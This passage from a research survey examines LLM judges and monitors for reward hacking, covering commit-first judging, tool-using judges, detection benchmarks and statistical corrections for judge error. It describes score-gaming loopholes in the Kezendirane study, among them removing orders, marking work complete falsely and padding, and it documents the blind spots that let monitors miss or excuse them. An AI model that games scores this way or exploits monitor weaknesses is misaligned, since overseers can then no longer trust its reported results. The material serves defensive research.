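The wording of an ordinary judge's instructions mattered as much as these remedies. For the same picked programs, Llama-3.1-8B understated quality by 0.11 under a strict prompt and overstated it by 0.72 under a lenient one.

### A strong judge with a wrong answer of its own

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) repeated the test with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks in twelve batches of eight, and the best two solutions in each batch seeded the next. Half of each solution's score came from tests visible to the search and half from the judge, which used a standard template from DeepEval, a popular evaluation package. Gozel counted a solution as gaming the score if it scored 0.8 or more but failed a hidden set of tests.

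In two runs of a task to merge overlapping intervals, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs gamed the score. The winning program merged intervals that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Claude Opus 4.8 found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave that as a reason for full marks. Under commit-first judging, no program gamed the score in either run.

On the second task, parsing durations written as text, commit-first judging raised the number of gamed programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted malformed durations, so candidates that made the same mistake matched it. In one run, the programs settled at 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same score as the judge's own program, while the search reported 0.99. On the other two tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start and there was nothing to game.

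Gozel suggests a quick check in advance: have the judge solve the task a few times and run its solutions against hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, which matches the bad result. It solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, but commit-first judging worked there in both runs. If the judge's true success rate is one in three, two good runs would happen about one time in nine. Either three attempts were too few to measure its ability or the result was partly luck.

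A smaller model can be the better judge of a particular task. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, and with the ordinary template only 4 of 96 programs gamed its score. That was a single run, and the whole study covers four short tasks. (Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.)

Commit-first judging is rare in practice. Gozel examined the default templates of eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 for tasks where the method would make sense, but none used it. Nine had the judge solve the problem step by step with the candidate already in view, much like the prompt that failed in Zhou's test.

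### Judges that run code or look things up

Tools can give a judge evidence that is in neither the response nor the model's memory. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that search for facts, query logs and tables, run programs and check mathematics formally. Such a judge could reject an answer that looks right to every judge without tools, so Zhou's argument about panels may not apply to it.

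Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using pairs of long factual answers in which they had planted errors in one answer. Their system splits an answer into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. A language model then reads the findings and picks the better answer. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 63 to 81 per cent when the prompt was one line long, but only from 78 to 80 per cent when the prompt was more detailed.

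The detailed prompt asks the judge to write its own response before comparing. Prompting alone brought most of the gain that the search tool did, though the two prompts also differ in other ways and GPT-4o is an old model. Findeis and colleagues conclude that tools help in many cases but not all.

Models can also learn when to use a tool. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small judges to write and run Python while comparing responses. A correct verdict earned the full reward of 1 only if the code ran without errors in at most three calls and the output followed the required format. Otherwise it earned 0.1. The judges beat comparable judges without tools by up to 7.7 per cent on pairwise comparisons. For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, however, Xu and colleagues gave the format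 credit only when the judge used no tools. This discourages needless code, but it also means the judge relies on appearance for the open-ended responses where many reward model exploits occur.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system in which the judge first answers from memory, searches the web if it is uncertain, and passes the case to a person if it is still uncertain. This is a sensible way to spend money on ordinary errors. However, it would miss a case like Gozel's interval program, where the judge gave the fault full marks, unless the judge's measured confidence happened to be low.

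Judges also need the right kind of evidence. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) asked judges about results across the research literature on perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and giving judges eight retrieved passages did not solve the problem. Finding the median across a whole literature requires all the data, and eight passages contain almost none of it.

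Running code has the same weakness when the tests are incomplete. Every gamed program in Gozel's interval task passed the visible tests, because no visible test included two intervals that lie next to each other without touching. A judge that wrote its own tests might have added that case, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated such intervals as ones that should merge, so its test would probably have required merging them.

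Open-ended responses usually can't be checked by running them or matching them to a single answer. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a list of criteria before it reads the response, but leaves this for future work. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy can still learn to satisfy such a list with worse answers.

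## Telling a gamed score from an honest failure

Comparing two responses can show that the reward model ranked them wrongly, but not why. A poor response may score high because of noise, including ordinary mistakes in the response that the model missed. The response is an exploit only if one of the model's biases raised its score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* similarly defines reward hacking, for judges used in training, as growth in the credit from the judge's biases while true quality stays level or falls.

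### What each finding needs as evidence

Comparing an output with a better response or a correct answer can show that it is poor. Showing that it exploited the score also requires testing the cause, which takes only the reward half of the edited-pair test and no judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a padded wrong answer gets a reward of 6 and a short right answer gets 5. If cutting the padding lowers the wrong answer's reward to 4, the padding explains why it scored higher than the right answer. If the reward stays at 6, something else explains the higher score.

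The evidence a developer needs depends on the decision. They can drop a poor response from the training data without knowing why it scored well. To repair the reward model, they need to know the cause, because training it to ignore padding won't fix errors that came from noise. Stopping a training run for reward hacking, or reporting that an agent cheated, also requires evidence of exploitation. Honest failures are common, and treating each one as cheating would make the real cases hard to find among the false alarms.

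### Three episodes with the same score

Kezendirane (November 2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task where exploits and honest failures can look alike. An agent receives a list of orders and must record what was delivered for each, citing the right delivery record. The score it sees is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The task deliberately includes two loopholes, which let the agent remove orders from the list and mark an order complete without doing the work. True progress is the share of required orders with a correct entry.

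Three scripted episodes with six orders show the problem:

| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed all six orders, with mistakes in three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Processed three, then marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Processed three, then removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score and the true progress are the same in all three cases, so the gap between them cannot identify the exploits. To identify them, a program replays the agent's actions, repairs the result by putting removed orders back on the list or clearing unsupported completion marks, and recalculates the score. If the score falls, the loophole had inflated it. The program assigns the labels, so they don't depend on any judge's opinion. The labels describe behaviour and cannot separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

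### What the monitors caught

A monitor is a judge that reads a record of an agent's actions and flags misconduct. Kezendirane tested monitors on 60 episodes by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which was not told to cheat. Fourteen episodes contained an attempt to use a loophole, and 12 of those attempts raised the score. Another 35 were honest failures, and the visible score was higher than true progress in 29 of them. Nine were honest successes, and Kezendirane excluded the other two from the comparison.

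Each monitor gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a flag. A narrow prompt described the two loopholes and limited manipulation to them. A broad prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress, with the two loopholes as examples. In the table, AUC measures how well the suspicion scores separate exploit attempts from the honest failures whose visible scores were inflated. Guessing would give 0.5.

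| Monitor | Prompt | Exploit attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Narrow | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Broad | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Narrow | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Program with two rules | None | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Kezendirane registered the broad prompt as the main test before collecting the data, with a target AUC of 0.70. Gemini met the target, but Llama, the small monitor, missed it. With only 14 exploit attempts, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.53 to 0.77 for Llama and 0.66 to 0.93 for Gemini. Gemini is probably the better monitor here, since it caught the same four exploits as Llama and five more, but the size of its lead is too uncertain to rely on.

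Changing the prompt only moved the small monitor from missing most exploits to flagging most honest failures. A further study, with 300 episodes by a 3-billion-parameter agent, suggests the monitor wasn't reacting to inflated scores at all. With the narrow prompt, it flagged 48 per cent of honest failures and 35 per cent of honest successes. In nearly all of those failures, the visible score was below true progress because the agent had done correct work without marking it complete.

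The program's perfect catch rate is less impressive than it looks, because its two rules follow the conditions used to define an exploit attempt. It still illustrates that once a developer knows a loophole well enough to write a rule for it, a language model adds little.

### An exploit that Gemini described and excused

Kezendirane kept a third loophole, padding, out of every prompt and the rules. Each episode has four required orders and two extra ones that aren't part of the task. An agent that completes two required orders scores 0.50. If it then adds the two extra orders to its list and completes them, its score rises to 4/6, or 0.67, with half the required work still undone.

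Gemini flagged none of the first five scripted padding episodes and none of 25 new ones in a replication, whichever prompt or evidence it was given. In 16 of its 20 explanations for the first set, it correctly described the extra work on orders outside the task but classified the episode as an incomplete task. The broad prompt's definition clearly covers padding, but Gemini didn't connect the extra orders to the higher score.

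The replication also included 25 honest failures with the same number of unfinished orders. With the broad prompt and the full log of actions, Gemini flagged seven of these and none of the exploits, so on this set it was more likely to flag an honest failure than an exploit. The honest failures had a larger gap between score and progress (0.50, compared with 0.17 for padding), which may have made them look more suspicious.

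Given the full log, Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 25 padding episodes and none of the honest failures, so counting flags alone would have favored it over Gemini. But all 25 explanations claimed that the agent had removed required orders from the list, when it had added orders. Kezendirane then gave the model more structured evidence, a computed list of what each action had changed. It still flagged all 25 padding episodes, but it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures, and its explanations for the padding episodes again described things that hadn't happened.

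Padding is a mild exploit that a person might also see as harmless extra work. All the padding episodes came from one script. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a cheap model and ran with minimal reasoning, so stronger models of late 2026 may do better. Kezendirane suggests asking the monitor to recalculate the score without the questioned action, but hasn't tested this.

### Larger tests of detection

Stronger models have also accepted hacks for similar reasons. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic records of coding agents, 249 of which contain no hacks. Models used as monitors often let a hack pass because the user had accepted the result or the agent had disclosed the shortcut. They also described hacks as mere engineering deficiencies, even when given a more directed prompt.

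GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 45 per cent when it read each record alone and 63 per cent when it compared records in a group. These figures are macro F1 scores, which average how well the monitor identifies hacked and clean records, although the paper sometimes wrongly describes them as the share of hacks found. A monitor that never flagged anything would score about 33 per cent, and random guessing would score about 50. A monitor can score below 50 if it flags too little. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was right every time it flagged a record but missed most of the hacks.

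Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, report much better results. They combined eleven public datasets and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. AUC ranged from 0.82 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.96 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. GPT-5 Nano flagged 35 per cent of the clean examples, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 2 per cent.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an AUC of 0.96 on *RH-Detect* and 0.80 in Kezendirane's main test. The clean examples probably explain much of the difference. In *RH-Detect* they are mostly good-faith answers and normal runs, and nobody selected them for inflated scores. A high AUC on such a benchmark shows that a monitor can distinguish cheating from ordinary work, which is easier than distinguishing cheating from a failure that happened to score well.

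The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, the two sources with long records of tool use, than on the other four sources. Even so, the figures imply that Qwen 3.5 Flash classified at least 64 per cent of the TRACE records correctly, a higher share than GPT-5.2 could have achieved given its score of 45. Qwen 3.5 Flash is unlikely to be the more capable model, so differences in the prompt and set-up probably matter a great deal.

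Monitors also catch more hacks when they can read the agent's reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4 caught 82 per cent of hacks with the reasoning, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and 44 per cent with only the actions and their results. A suspected reward model exploit is often a finished response with no reasoning attached, so detection rates measured with reasoning are too optimistic for these cases.

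*EvilGenie* found that language model judges were highly effective at catching unambiguous cases of reward hacking in programming, and that hidden tests added little. An honest solution with a bug fails hidden tests just as a hack does, so a failure doesn't show which of the two occurred.

Comparing outputs over time can reveal an exploit that looks harmless in a single response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise, to the scores of a Qwen3.5-27B judge. Small policies learned to exploit the bias in six training runs, and the researchers could tell roughly when each exploit began. The detectors received the outputs and scores but no information about the bias. Two monitors that examined steps in isolation each missed three of the six exploits. An agent that compared early and late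 outputs found all six, and its best version estimated when they began to within 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found all six but was less precise about when they began. All six runs contained an exploit, so the results give no false alarm rate.

### Whether naming the flaw helps

If a judge sees a flaw but excuses it, an obvious remedy is to name the flaw in the prompt. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a warning about the particular bias.

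| Judge | Fake citations | Confident tone | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 → 90.6 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 97.6 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 95.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 → 82.8 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 95.0 → 94.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 → 74.8 | 92.8 → 96.4 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 76.4 → 75.4 |

The warning helped a lot with fake citations but hardly at all with formatting or length. It worked better on citations than asking the judge to review its own verdict afterwards. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 errors, the warning fixed 62 and the review fixed 28. During the review, the judge typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased.

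These gains may come with false alarms that the test cannot detect. Yin and colleagues always put the cit ​ations, tone or formatting being tested on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100 per cent in the first column. Lukassen and colleagues, by contrast, varied the placement in their tests of emotional tone.

Results from code review show that changing a judge's prompt can make it reject many more correct programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether programs met their specifications. On one set of problems, also asking for an explanation cut false acceptances from 19 to 0 but raised rejections of correct programs from 184 to 451. The prompt didn't name a flaw, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of naming one. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Compared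 with neutral wording, asking models, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, to identify violations raised the share of security flaws they found by 16 percentage points, while asking them to verify compliance lowered it by 3.5. Without the matching false alarm rate, the 16-point gain could reflect either better detection or just a greater tendency to flag code.

A general warning may not be enough either, since gpt-oss-120b approved the invented rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment despite being told to look for outputs written to gain a high score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) is more specific, giving its judge, GLM-5, the scoring metric, the obvious way to game it and an example of a response that does so. The judge then decides separately whether the response under review exploited the metric and how good the answer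 is. It can therefore rate an answer as poor without calling it an exploit, but someone has to know the exploit well enough to supply the example.

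## Measuring the judge's errors and what acting on them costs

A judge's verdicts alone don't show how many exploits it missed or how many good outputs it wrongly called exploits. People can estimate both by labeling a sample of the suspected exploits and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. Epidemiologists have long used the same idea to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply it to language model judges.

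### Correcting a count of confirmed exploits

Suppose that a share $\theta$ of the suspected exploits are real. The judge confirms a share $d$ of the real ones (its detection rate) and a share $a$ of the good outputs (its false alarm rate). The total share that it confirms is then

$$p = d\,\theta + a\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\theta = \frac{p-a}{d-a}$$

The second formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation.

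The table compares two detection rates for a judge reviewing 1,000 suspected exploits, of which 400 are real. The false alarm rate is 0.1 in both columns. In both, the developer uses a detection rate of 0.6 in the correction, having measured it on an earlier sample.

| | True detection rate 0.6 | True detection rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real exploits confirmed | 240 | 80 |
| Good outputs confirmed (false alarms) | 60 | 60 |
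| Total confirmed | 300 | 140 |
| Corrected estimate of the real share | 40% | 8% |
| Share of confirmations that are wrong | 20% | 43% |

In the first column, the judge flags 30 per cent of the suspects as exploits, and the correction recovers the true 40 per cent. In the second column, the judge misses more exploits because the outputs have become more convincing, and the old correction gives a worse estimate than the raw 14 per cent. With the current detection rate of 0.2, the formula would again give 40 per cent. The labelled sample therefore has to come from the suspected exploits themselves, not from ordinary chatbot answers.

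The sample also has to include outputs that the judge approved, because people who review only the confirmed exploits will find false alarms but none of the exploits that the judge missed.

Even a perfect correction fixes only the total number of exploits. It doesn't identify the 60 good outputs among the 300 confirmed ones, or the 160 exploits among the other 700. A total can also look accurate because errors cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

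### How many labels the correction needs

The uncertainty in the estimate comes from the judge's verdicts on $n$ suspects and from people's labels on $m_1$ real exploits and $m_0$ good outputs. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(d-a)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0}\right]$$

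In the example, a random sample of 200 suspects would contain about 80 exploits and 120 good outputs. The formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 12 points on either side of the estimate, or 28 to 52 per cent. If the developer ignored the judge and counted the exploits among the 200 labels, the interval would be about 7 points on either side. The first interval is wider because the formula divides by $d-a$, which is 0.5 here, and so doubles every sampling error.

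A judge must be quite accurate before the correction beats the labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on exploits and good outputs, Lee and colleagues' condition requires it to be right at least 85 per cent of the time, even with unlimited verdicts. At 90 per cent, the correction is better only if between 17 and 83 per cent of the suspected exploits are real. None of the seven judges they assessed against the condition met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

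Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unlucky sample. PPI stands for prediction-powered inference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it in this form:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\big(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of exploits among the human labels, and the two $p$ terms are the shares that the judge confirms among all suspects and in the sample. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is, and is about 0.57 in the example when the number of verdicts is large. Suppose people label 43 per cent of the sample as exploits, and the judge confirms 33 per cent of the sample but 30 per cent of all suspects. The sample probably has a slightly higher share of exploits than the full set of suspects, so PPI++ lowers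 the estimate to 41.3 per cent. With 1,000 verdicts, it narrows the interval only slightly, to about 6 points on either side. If the judge's verdicts are uninformative, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

PPI++ needs labels from a random sample of the suspects. If the labelled set contains a different share of exploits from the full set of suspects, perhaps because a developer sought out extra ones, the Rogan-Gladen estimator still works but the standard form of prediction-powered inference does not. Lee and colleagues show this in simulations where the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

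Very small samples can give absurd results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* corrected four estimates using a dataset with only three labels of one kind, and three of the corrected estimates were below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 labelled items for each of two systems gave an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for the difference between the systems. More labels would narrow that interval, but they wouldn't justify applying error rates from one set of outputs to another.

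### When the error rates change

A judge's error rates can change when it grades optimized outputs, even if developers use the same judge and prompt throughout. Lee and colleagues assume that the rates stay the same under those conditions. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the Qwen3-4B judge rejected 35 per cent of wrong answers before training and 9 per cent afterwards, although neither the judge nor its prompt had changed. It rejected about 4 per cent of right answers both times. A developer who applied the earlier rates to the later verdicts would estimate that 15 per cent of the answers were wrong, when 80 per cent were.

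Error rates can also differ between two models that nobody has trained against the judge. Fiedler compared biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But the judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers, so their verdicts put Qwen ahead:

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 (points) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
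|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |

Using one set of error rates for both models made the raw verdicts' error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. The 95 per cent intervals excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion looked well supported. With separate rates, the Rogan-Gladen intervals ran from about −64 points to at least +35, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead but overestimated its lead.

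Fiedler recommends publishing Youden's J, $J = d - a$, for each model being judged. Any mismatch in the error rates shifts the corrected estimate by an amount proportional to $1/J$. In the worked example, J starts at 0.5, so a one-point error in the share confirmed moves the estimate by 2 points. When the detection rate falls to 0.2, J is 0.1 and the same error moves the estimate by 10 points. For the biology answers from Gemma 3, J was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. A developer who had checked J first would have known not to trust the correction.

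A similar J for two sets of outputs is reassuring, but applying the same correction to both can still distort the comparison. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J between the same two models, whose true accuracy was almost equal, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points.

Researchers sometimes apply error rates measured on one kind of data to another kind, without any way to check that they hold there. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so the correction for human-human pairs relies on an assumption the paper calls plausible but untested.

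The correction also fails if the judge confirms nothing, because $p$ is then zero and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true defect rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed food-ordering agent whose automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

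In this case, the judge had flagged many of the problems. In a batch of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. But its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The final check did not use the judge's scores anyway and failed a conversation only for crashes and similar faults. A developer should therefore measure the detection rate of the decision the system acts on, not just that of the judge's comments.

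### ARES and its validation

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a small human check of the judge in its system, which searches for unsafe behaviour and then retrains both the reward model and the policy. A language model called the Safety Mentor writes harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones, such as one from a forensics expert who needs a realistic fake video for a courtroom demonstration. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, responds, and a judge based on another Qwen model rates the response from 0 (complete refusal) to 5 (extremely harmful help).

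Liang and colleagues randomly selected 100 of these requests and responses and had three security researchers label each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers always agreed that a response was safe when the judge had given it a 0, and agreed that it was unsafe 96 per cent of the time when the judge had given it a higher score. DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as a second judge, agreed with 98 per cent of the safe verdicts and 97 per cent of the unsafe ones.

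These are good results, but the correction needs different rates. The published percentages measure how often people agree with each kind of verdict, whereas the detection and false alarm rates are the shares of truly unsafe and truly safe responses that the judge calls unsafe. Calculating those rates from the percentages also requires the number of verdicts of each kind, which the percentages leave out. Suppose the judge called 60 of the 100 responses unsafe. About 2.4 of those verdicts would be wrong, and since all 40 safe verdicts were right, the false alarm rate would be $2.4/42.4$, or 6 per cent. If it had called 90 responses unsafe, the same agreement would mean a false alarm rate of 26 per cent.

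None of the judge's 40 safe verdicts was wrong, so it missed no unsafe response in the sample. Up to about 7 per cent of its safe verdicts could still be wrong in general. With only 10 safe verdicts and no errors, the limit would be about 26 per cent.

The task was also fairly easy, because only a complete refusal gets a 0, and both people and language models can recognize one. The responses came from a policy that had not yet been trained to satisfy this judge or a reward model repaired with its help. The sample therefore supports using the judge on responses from that policy, but agreement could be lower on responses from the retrained one.

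### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

DeepSeek-V3.2's agreement would mean little without the human labels, because two judges can agree by making the same mistakes. In the example of 1,000 suspected exploits, the judge that detects 60 per cent of the real ones makes 220 mistakes, so it is right 78 per cent of the time. A second judge with the same error rates would agree with it on 70 per cent of the suspects if their mistakes were independent, and on all of them if their mistakes were identical. Neither judge would be any more accurate in the second case, and both would miss the same 160 exploits.

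Two judges that often agree could both be accurate or could be making the same errors, and strong judges from different companies do share many errors. Human labels help tell which is true, provided that people don't also make those errors.

### Limits of human labels

The correction formulas assume that human labels are correct. Suppose that people labelling the 1,000 suspects miss half of the 160 exploits that the judge missed, because the same convincing text fools both, and make no other mistakes. They would count 320 exploits instead of 400. The judge confirms 240 of those, so its detection rate appears to be 75 per cent instead of 60. The correction then estimates that 32 per cent of the suspects are exploits, which matches the human count, but the true share is 40 per cent. Labelling more outputs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

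Human labelers could plausibly make mistakes of this kind on suspected exploits. A reward model learns from people's choices, so a policy trained to score highly can also find text that appeals to people for the wrong reasons. Some of the wrong mathematics answers that judges accepted had correct working up to the final sum, and a hurried human reader could easily accept them too. Human labels are much more reliable when the suspected exploit is gibberish or missing punctuation.

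The labelling procedure can also lead annotators to share the judge's errors. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls labels towards it. In the ARES validation, the annotators used the same written policy as the judge. This makes the comparison fair, but if the policy overlooks some kind of harm, both can follow it correctly and still miss that harm.

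Labellers should judge the outputs before they see any verdict or reward score. A second person can then try to disprove each finding. A review of this kind confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected problems in the largest batch that Zhang and colleagues examined. The developer can also measure how often the human labellers are wrong on questions with known answers or programs with thorough tests.

### What a wrong verdict does in retraining

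To repair a reward model, developers usually add training pairs in which the exploit is the rejected response and a better response is preferred. A judge's errors then become errors in that data. If the judge mistakes an exploit for a good response, developers leave it out of the new pairs and it keeps its high reward. If they instead use the judge's top-ranked response as the preferred one, and that response is the exploit, training raises the exploit's reward.

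A false alarm puts a good response on the rejected side of a preference pair. In the worked example, this would happen in 60 of the 300 pairs built from the judge's confirmations. If the detection rate fell to 0.2, it would happen in 60 of 140. The reward model could learn from such pairs to penalize whatever made those responses good, such as admitting uncertainty or giving a warning the user needed.

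The training loss makes these mistakes especially influential. If $\Delta$ is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's, the strength of the push on the two scores is

$$\left|\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big(-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big)\right| = \sigma(-\Delta)$$

When the reward model already ranks a pair correctly by 2 points, the push is 0.12. When the rejected response leads by 2 points, the push is 0.88, about seven times as strong. Suspected exploits have high rewards by definition, so the rejected response starts out ahead in nearly all of the new pairs. The stronger push is useful if the response really is an exploit and harmful if it is a false alarm.

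### Building training pairs without a judge

Adv-RM, the search by Bukharin and colleagues, relies on the second reward model's low score rather than a judge when building training pairs. Each suspected exploit becomes the rejected response, and the preferred response is an ordinary one with an above-average reward from the target reward model. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer works.

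Skipping the judge is reasonable if nearly every attack produces a poor response. In the synthetic experiment, the attack met the strict definition of success on all 128 test prompts. Against the three large reward models, people confirmed between 79 and 100 per cent of the attacks. At 79 per cent, about a fifth of the pairs might not contain a clearly worse response, although some of those pairs would do little damage because their two responses are similar in quality.

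Policies trained with the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. Their best performance rose only slightly, so the repair mainly delayed reward hacking. It also took about 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. In the synthetic experiment, adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, probably because the exploits were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

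Bukharin and colleagues used language model judges afterwards to test the policies and to check whether new attacks on the repaired models succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 judged the attacks. An exploit that fooled it would have counted as a failed attack, so the repaired models may be somewhat less robust than the results suggest.

REFORM, the method from Pathmanathan and Huang, finds its training examples without a judge or a second reward model. It looks for variants of a response that should keep the original's "preferred" or "rejected" label but that the reward model scores inconsistently with it. The reward model then trains on a small number of these failures. This improved robustness by an average of 35 to 45 per cent on two preference datasets, with no loss of quality on ordinary data. The main risk is that a variant changes more than intended. If a rewrite of a good response is worse than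 the original, its inherited label is wrong and training teaches the reward model to overrate it.

### How far ARES's repair depends on its judge

ARES sorts failures into three groups. In type A, the reward model gives a high score to a harmful response written by the Safety Mentor, but the policy responds safely. In type B, the policy responds harmfully and the reward model gives it a low score. In type C, both fail. Types A and C supply pairs for repairing the reward model, and then the prompts from types B and C go into the policy's training.

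Liang and colleagues claim that this separates the repair from the judge, because the policy trains against the repaired reward model, not the judge's scores. They are partly right. For type A, the Safety Mentor writes both the harmful and the safe response, and a separate safety classifier, ShieldGemma, filters the prompts, so an error by the judge can't swap the two responses.

The judge labels the policy's own response as harmful or harmless, which determines which failures count as type A and which as type C. If it misses a harmful response, the prompt can drop out of the policy's training and the response never becomes a rejected example. If it labels a harmless response as harmful and the reward model gave that response a high score, the response can become a rejected example.

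The judge also influences which attacks ARES tries next. After a successful attack, the weight $w$ of each element used in it, such as its topic or persona, rises to

$$w' = \min\left(w\left[1 + 0.2\cdot\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\cdot\min\left(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\,1\right)\right],\ 0.15\right)$$

where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's harm score and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. The highest harm score adds up to 20 per cent to the weight each time, and a score of 0 adds nothing. ARES then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Over thousands of attempts, the search will concentrate on topics where the judge notices harm and neglect those where it doesn't, so the repair data will contain fewer examples of exactly the harms that the judge overlooks.

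ARES uses the same judging prompt again at the end to measure the policy's safety. A second search found vulnerabilities in 4.3 per cent of attempts, down from 63.5 per cent before the repair, but both searches would count a harm that the judge can't detect as safe. The claim of independence therefore applies only to the final training signal. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the judge limits how well ARES can work.

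RewardBench provides better evidence for the repair because its response pairs have fixed labels, so the results don't depend on the ARES judge. On RewardBench's hardest safety category, the reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7 to 94.8 per cent, and its scores outside safety fell by less than half a point.

### The cost of correcting too much

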